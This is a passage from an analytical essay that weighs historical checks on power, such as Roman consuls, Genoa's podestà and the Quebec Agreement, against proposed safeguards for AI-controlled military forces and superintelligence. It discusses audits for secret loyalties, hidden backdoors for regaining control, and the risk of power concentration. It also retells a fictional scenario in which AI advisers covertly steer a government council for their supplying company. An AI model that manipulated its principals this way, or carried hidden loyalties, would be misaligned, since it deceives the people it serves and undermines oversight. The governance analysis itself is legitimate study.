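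A fingerprint shows that a model has changed, but the parties would still have to agree on who may change it. They would need to update the model to correct mistakes and deal with weapons invented after they signed. If every party had to approve a change, any one of them could block a necessary repair. If a majority could approve it, three of five rulers could turn the enforcer against the other two, as Riina did with the Sicilian Commission.

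The parties could avoid this choice by making the agreement impossible to change, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that it might continue indefinitely even if they all came to regret it. The Genoese replaced their podestà every year and improved the rules as they found weaknesses. A treaty enforced by AI could also have a fixed term, with the AI system built to shut down unless the parties renewed the treaty. The approach of the expiry date might be dangerous, as the end of a command had been for Caesar.

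### Old devices for sharing control

Forethought also proposes ways to keep one person from controlling a country's AI forces, many of which have historical counterparts. For example, it suggests requiring several senior officials to approve orders to military AI systems, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Rome's consuls could similarly veto each other, but only in person, whereas software could require every approval wherever the officials were. Approvals take time, though, and a commander who expects a surprise attack will not want to wait for them.

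The United States and Britain tried a similar arrangement with nuclear weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Forethought mentions, they promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave up this right in 1948, when the United States was much the stronger partner. A veto that exists only on paper may not last once the balance of power that produced it changes.

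Armed forces could also buy their AI systems from several independent developers, much as Rome divided its armies between two consuls. Forethought adds that using a model without safeguards should require several people to agree, just as Rome's treasury released money for war only on the Senate's instructions. Separate teams would control different stages of a model's development, much as eight officials from different districts shared Genoa's administration.

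Audits of AI systems for secret loyalties resemble the audit that a podestà faced at the end of his term, except that auditors would have to find a disloyal system before anyone gave it weapons. The Genoese could wait until the term was over because a bad podestà could do only limited harm in a year with a small guard.

Rotating command might work better with AI forces than it did with legions. An AI system need not become more loyal to a commander the longer it serves under him, and its designers could make it reject his orders once his term ended. Sulla could not have talked such an army into following him. But a commander with enough technical control could change the date his command expired, or leave a hidden way to regain control of the system.

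An unarmed capital would be harder to preserve. Rome's sacred boundary worked because soldiers had to cross it on foot, in public. A cyberattack can reach a parliament unseen from anywhere. The legislators' own AI advisers could also be a danger. In a fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a company supplies the AI systems that advise a government council, and the systems subtly steer the council's decisions in the company's favour. Legislators would need independent advisers as well as an unarmed capital. Forethought recommends giving members of all parties access to AI that can help with strategy.

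A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought admits, just as one of the consuls ignored the Senate's vote for disarmament in 50 BC. Forethought expects some to be harder to remove, such as limits that a supplier enforces in its own software. 80,000 Hours adds that most powerful people have a selfish reason to support safeguards, because a rival might seize power. Roman senators accepted short terms of office for much the same reason. That reason is strongest before anyone knows who will be ahead, and it weakens once one person thinks he can win.

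The table summarises the nine restraints. Its last column shows which judgements have some direct evidence and which rest on analogy.

| Restraint | What it depended on | Would AI forces supply it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength that rivals can see | Rivals could count men and see walls | Only if auditors can examine unreleased models | Reports from company insiders |
| Costly war | Attackers lost men and property | Unclear; losses could be slight or total | Analogy |
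| Joint gains | Rivals earned some income only together | Yes, while they need one another's chips and goods | Present supply chains, then analogy |
| Power to withdraw | A castle protected what a baron took back | Partly; owners can withdraw chips, but others may keep copies of models | Analogy |
| Common enemy | No rival made a separate deal with the enemy | Possibly, if all of them fear uncontrolled AI | Statements by company leaders |
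| Outside enforcer | The enforcer gained more from peace than from joining an attack | In theory, but nobody can yet verify its loyalty | Theory, and audits of test models |
| Unarmed seat of government | Soldiers had to cross a visible boundary | Poorly, because cyberattacks cross it unseen | Analogy |
| Rotating command | Commanders left before soldiers grew loyal to them | Perhaps better than before, if commanders cannot alter the system | Analogy |
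| Soldiers who may refuse | Rulers needed the consent of many people | No, unless designers build refusal in | Theory, and tests of legal compliance |

### One secure ruler or several armed ones

If many of these restraints fail, several rulers with AI forces may be more dangerous than one. Some people therefore think the safest outcome could be for one person, or a small group that cooperates well, to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

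One argument against a balance of power is that superintelligence could keep inventing new weapons and improving itself, so rivals would never have time to learn what deterred one another. Whoever was most willing to strike first would have an advantage. Preventing this might require such close surveillance of everyone that power would end up concentrated anyway.

Those who would trust a single ruler argue that past rulers did much of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or believed flattering advisers. They think a ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have none of these problems and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself. They also argue that most people wish others at least a little good, and that a ruler who felt completely safe would have centuries to reflect and become kinder. They accept that a truly cruel ruler would be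 a catastrophe.

Augustus's career gives some support to the argument that security makes a ruler more restrained. As one of three insecure triumvirs, he helped draw up lists of people whom anyone was allowed to kill. Once he had no serious rival, he governed with much more restraint. But he still needed soldiers, taxpayers and senators to run his empire, and that need, rather than his security, may have restrained him. Suharto was secure for decades, yet his children still preyed on Indonesia's businessmen.

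The pessimistic view starts from that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even harsh governments have had to meet some human needs because people did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the police. A ruler whose machines did all of this could ignore everyone else without losing anything. They think people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power, and that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

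The hopeful argument makes a stronger case that rivals are dangerous than that a secure ruler would be kind. If AI does produce decisive new weapons every few months, an armed balance like Genoa's would probably not last. But no ruler has ever had the complete security the argument relies on, so there is no evidence of how it affects people. A would-be ruler would also have to defeat or absorb his rivals to become secure, and until then he would have the same fears as the triumvirs.
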